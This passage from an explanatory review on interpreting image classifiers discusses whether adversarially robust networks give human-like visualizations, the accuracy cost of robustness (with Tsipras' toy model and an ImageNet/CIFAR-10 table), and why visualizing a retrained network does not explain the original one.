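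The review also cautions that claims about how closely robust networks match human vision rest mostly on visualizations of their internal representations. This risks circular reasoning, because if recognisable images are the evidence that a network uses human-like features, those features can't also be the evidence that the images are trustworthy. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) adds that there are countless equally good directions for making an image look more like a class. A recognisable result therefore shows that the network's direction is one of many that make sense to people, but not that the network and a person rely on the same details.

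The prediction test by Zimmermann and colleagues provides firmer evidence. In it, synthetic images of the robust ResNet-50 helped people more than those of the ordinary version. But when the questions became slightly harder, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues asked the harder questions only about an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, so it is unclear whether the robust network would keep its advantage on them.

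### The cost in accuracy

The patterns that adversarial training removes can be useful. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified classification problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each barely related to the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is four standard deviations from zero, so it gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely on these features. But shifting each of them by 0.08 against the label changes the mean to −0.04 times the label, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. Adversarial training produces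 a classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time with or without the shift.

No classifier can avoid the trade-off in this problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error is at most $\gamma$, its accuracy under such shifts is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can be at most 19% accurate on shifted ones. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the problem itself. Real photographs needn't have this structure, but the measured losses follow a similar pattern:

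| Dataset and source | Limit $\epsilon$ | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues | 0.08 | 92.20 | 91.77 |
| CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues | 0.31 | 92.20 | 88.38 |
| CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues | 1.25 | 92.20 | 75.75 |
| Restricted ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 3 | 98.01 | 92.39 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 3 | 76.13 | 57.90 |
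| ImageNet, Wong and colleagues | 3 | 74.03 | 61.23 |

The percentages are accuracies on unperturbed photographs. On the full ImageNet, accuracy falls by 13 to 18 points, which leaves the robust ResNet-50 well below the ordinary VGG16, an older design that reached 73.36% in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Including unperturbed photographs in each training batch recovers some of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the largest limit, it raised accuracy on unperturbed photographs from 75.75% to 81.74% but lowered accuracy on perturbed ones from 39.76% to 34.45%.

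A smaller limit is a more promising compromise for anyone who mainly wants clear images. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that even weak adversarial training gives gradients that people can interpret, with test accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 figures, the smallest limit lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Networks trained this way don't resist strong perturbations well, but that matters less if robustness isn't the goal.

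### Which network does the picture explain?

Nielsen and colleagues argue for changing the training because regularisers can distort what the network has learned. They say the image would ideally come directly from the model, unmodified. Engstrom and colleagues similarly warn that regularisation may suppress useful features, and they claim that their own images are based entirely on the model, without additional bias.

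The criticism of regularisers is sound, as the earlier fur and zebra examples showed, and an unregularised image of a robust network avoids the problem. If people will use the robust network, its clear images explain the network they care about, and they can decide whether the clarity and robustness are worth the lost accuracy. They could also design the network differently from the start, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest.

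A clearer image of a retrained network doesn't explain the original network. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on the features that a network learns. Training therefore builds the assumption about what people can recognise into the network, rather than applying it when the image is generated. The assumption no longer distorts the image, because the network itself has changed.

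A visualization of a network trained on cut-out objects can mislead people about the ordinary network. Suppose that an ordinary network adds 3 to its "potted plant" score for a plant and 2 for a table of the kind plants often stand on. A network trained only on cut-out plants adds 3 for the plant and nothing for the table, so its visualization is a clean picture of a plant. Someone who took this as an explanation of the ordinary network would not expect an empty table to raise the score, although it does. Similarly, training on cut-out dumbbells might have given Mordvintsev and colleagues a picture without an arm, but it would have hidden their finding that the ordinary network associated arms with dumbbells.

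Retraining also makes inner units hard to study. Two networks with the same classes both have a "cat" output, but channel 143 of a retrained network usually has no particular connection to channel 143 of the original, because training starts from random weights. The retrained network may have no unit that corresponds to the one a researcher wants to visualize.

Some researchers use robust networks as stand-ins to study how networks learn in general. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that training the higher layers of a network also improves the features in its lower layers. They could show the filters in AlexNet's first layer directly, but to illustrate the effect in deep layers, they visualized an adversarially trained network. The images show the effect in that network. Concluding that ordinary networks learn the same way requires a further assumption.

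Wong and colleagues show images from adversarially trained networks in their main figures and the corresponding images from ordinary networks in an appendix. They also made networks easier to understand by retraining only the last layer. In a ResNet-50, that layer calculates each class score from 2,048 features. They replaced it with a sparse layer that uses only 20 to 30 features per class, which lowered the ordinary network's ImageNet accuracy from 74.03% to 72.24%.

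To test whether the sparse layer helped people, annotators were shown five of the features that a layer used for a class, with their weights but not the class name, and asked which of three photographs matched the class best. They agreed with the network in 63% of cases for the sparse layer and 36% for the original one, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The sparse layer makes its own predictions, so it doesn't fully explain the original classifier. But the features before it are unchanged, so a picture of one of them still shows a unit in the original network.
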